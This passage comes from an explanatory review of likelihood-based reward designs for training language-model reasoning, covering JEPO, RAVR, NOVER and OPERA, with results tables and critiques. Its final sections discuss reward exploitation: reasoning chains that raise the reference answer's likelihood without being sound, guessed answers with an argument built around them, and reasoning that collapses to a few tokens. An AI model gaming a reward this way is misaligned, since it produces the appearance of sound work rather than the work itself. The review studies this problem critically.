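In the example, this is −1.204 for n = 1, −0.949 for n = 2 and −0.801 for n = 4, and it approaches −0.693 as n grows. Its gradient combines a reinforcement learning update, which favours reasoning that makes the reference answer likely, with a supervised update, which raises the likelihood of the reference answer given the sampled reasoning. Without reasoning, only ordinary supervised fine-tuning remains.

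Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems with short answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which used a program that recognises equivalent expressions, scored higher than JEPO on the training problems. On held-out problems, JEPO with n = 4 performed about as well without that program. Larger values of n improved accuracy for a given KL divergence from the reference policy. On long proofs, they report that JEPO raised the likelihood of the reference proofs above the level reached by supervised fine-tuning.

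### Comparing the rewards

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared six rewards using the same code:

- 1 if a sampled answer is right and 0 otherwise
- the probability of the reference answer
- the average probability of its tokens
- its log-probability
- its average log-probability per token, which is minus the logarithm of its perplexity
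- the JEPO reward with n = 4

The probability reward has the same average as a reward of 1 for matching the reference answer exactly, so training on it still maximises expected reward, with less noise from sampling. Training on the log-probability rewards instead maximises the lower bound on likelihood.

The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, each with 3 billion parameters. The table gives results for Llama on MATH and for Qwen on DeepScaleR, another set of mathematics problems. "Greedy" accuracy is measured by always choosing the most likely next token in the answer, and "sampled" accuracy is measured by drawing tokens according to their probabilities. Perplexity is measured on the reference answer after one chain of reasoning.

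| Training | Llama: greedy | Sampled | Perplexity | Qwen: greedy | Sampled | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.3 | 14.0% | 11.0% | 13.1 |
| Right or wrong | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 | 38.3% | 38.6% | 34.9 |
| Probability | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 | 38.7% | 36.8% | 15.3 |
| Average token probability | 44.0% | 38.4% | 3.0 | 39.2% | 28.8% | 2.3 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 | 37.9% | 25.8% | 1.8 |
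| Supervised, no reasoning | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.6 | 11.5% | 6.5% | 2.1 |

All four rewards lead to similar greedy accuracy, but the log-probability reward gives much lower perplexity and much lower sampled accuracy. The example with answers X and Y shows why these results can occur together. The likelihood optimum is right 58% of the time when sampled, but its most likely answer is X, so greedy decoding is right 70% of the time, the same as for the expected-reward optimum. The expected-reward optimum gives Y no probability, so its perplexity is infinite. The log-probability reward apparently trains a model to spread its probability over plausible answers, while the right-or-wrong reward trains it to concentrate its probability on one.

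Part of the difference in perplexity comes from how it is measured. The average log-probability after a single chain of reasoning understates the likelihood, especially for models whose chains lead to different answers. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues averaged over 32 chains, the perplexity of Qwen trained with the right-or-wrong reward fell from 34.9 to about 10.8. This is still far above the 1.8 for the log-probability reward, though the difference is smaller than in the table.

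### Long answers and the loss of reasoning

The probability reward fails on long answers because their probabilities are too small. At a perplexity of 3.62, a 100-token proof has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶, so the reward is negligible whatever the chain of reasoning. Taking the logarithm avoids this problem. Training Llama with the log-probability reward lowered its perplexity on a set of proofs from 3.62 to 3.04, while training with the probability reward left it unchanged.

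However, supervised fine-tuning without reasoning also reached 3.04. During training with the log-probability reward, the average length of the reasoning fell from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting, so the model had in effect stopped reasoning. On long answers, the experiments show only that the method turns into supervised training, although Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe log-probability rewards as a universal method.

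They suggest that this happens because, in the untrained model, shorter reasoning tends to go with a higher log-probability for the reference answer. Penalties for short reasoning or for moving away from the reference policy kept the reasoning long but made the results worse. The lower bound may add to the problem. In the X and Y example, suppose each chain commits to one answer by giving it a probability of 0.99, and 70% of chains commit to X. The true log-likelihood is −0.611, the same as for a policy that gives the two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 without any reasoning. But the average log-probability after one chain is −1.940 for the policy that reasons and −0.611 for the one that doesn't. The reward therefore favours dropping reasoning that commits to an uncertain answer, even when the reasoning does no harm.

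A larger n reduces this penalty, and JEPO's reasoning on proofs was in fact slightly longer, at 34 tokens for Llama and 14 for Qwen, but still very short. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that Tang and colleagues, who beat supervised training on proofs, trained for about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Tang and colleagues also report that JEPO does not work well on proofs if the log-probability is divided by the answer's length, while Kwiatkowski and colleagues found almost no difference between using the total and average log-probability, perhaps because the reasoning had disappeared in both cases.

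### RAVR, NOVER and OPERA

*RAVR* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same lower bound with a different q. The model sees the reference answer and writes reasoning that leads to it, as if solving the problem for the first time. The reward is how much this reasoning raises the answer's average token log-probability above the level reached by reasoning from the question alone, or zero if it doesn't raise it. A KL term trains the model to produce similar reasoning without seeing the answer.

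In theory, knowing the answer shifts probability towards useful reasoning. In the example with two chains, the posterior gives the good chain a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5, so the average probability of the reference answer rises from 0.5 to 0.82. This holds for the exact posterior, but a model that has the answer in its prompt may reason differently. Lin and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 on general questions and report that it scored 40.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 35.0% for GRPO.

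*NOVER* (2025) measures the perplexity of the reference answer given each chain of reasoning, then rewards the chain by its rank among the samples for the same prompt. Ranking keeps the reward from depending on how predictable the reference answer is. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 averaged 47.3% with NOVER and 38.9% after supervised fine-tuning across seven tasks, including general questions, stories and translation.

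NOVER also divides the log-perplexity by 1 + log t, where t is the number of reasoning tokens, and describes this as a correction for length bias. But the division can rank a longer chain above a shorter one even when the longer chain makes the answer less likely. For example, if the answer has a perplexity of 4 after 100 reasoning tokens and 5 after 1,000, the adjusted perplexities are 1.28 and 1.23, and the lower value ranks higher. A separate reward for chains that are both shorter and better than others works against this effect.

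*OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to creative writing. One part of the reward counts the steps where the model reconsiders, marked by words such as "wait" or "but", that also raise the log-probability of a reference text. A second part ranks each sample by the log-probability of the reference text after both the reasoning and the model's own response. The average benchmark score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rose from 18.5 to 41.0. The model also trained on 20,000 examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning, so the increase cannot be attributed entirely to the reward.

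### Whether a likely answer shows good reasoning

A chain of reasoning can make the reference answer likely without being sound. It might contain two errors that cancel, or the model might guess the answer and then build an argument around it. A right-or-wrong reward has the same weakness, because it depends only on the final answer. A likelihood reward has another weakness when the reference text is long, since a chain can also raise the reward by helping the model predict the text's style or wording.

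*NOVER* replies that a model which scores its own reasoning this way is not its own judge, because the reference answer is fixed and objective. A fixed answer rules out some forms of cheating but does not show whether the steps leading to it are sound. Lin and colleagues tested the steps more directly. They gave their model the answers to 50 hard questions that it had failed in all eight attempts, and asked it for reasoning. In more than half of the cases, GPT-5 judged the reasoning coherent and found no sign that the model had seen the answer. The answer can evidently help a model find good reasoning, but a large share of the chains still failed GPT-5's check, and the test did not examine whether the likelihood reward scores sound chains higher than unsound ones.

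Jiang and colleagues guard against exploitation by counting helpful steps, regardless of how much each one helps, and by limiting the reward for additional steps. They also show that reasoning matters in creative writing. When Qwen3-8B used reasoning written by three other models, its score on a writing benchmark rose from 25.7 to between 26.3 and 31.8. This is evidence that better reasoning improves the text. It doesn't show that perplexity identifies better reasoning, and on proofs the models lost their reasoning and reached their lowest perplexity with almost none. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn more generally that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence.

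Scoring against a single reference answer also penalises other correct answers. If the reference is "1/2" and the model writes "1/2" and "0.5" equally often, a good checker gives it full marks, but the probability of the reference answer is only 0.5. Adding up the probabilities of all equivalent answers would fix this exactly, but it usually takes too much computation. Tang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning has the advantage when a good checker exists. MaxRL avoids the problem because its likelihood covers every response that the checker accepts.

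The objection matters little in practice for short answers. In experiments on MATH, rewards based on one reference answer gave about the same accuracy as a right-or-wrong reward, and a model can learn the preferred notation without becoming worse at mathematics. The objection is more serious for proofs, because a valid proof may share few words or steps with the reference. The evidence on proofs is based on the probability the models assign to the reference text, so a model that had learned to write different, equally valid proofs would score badly.
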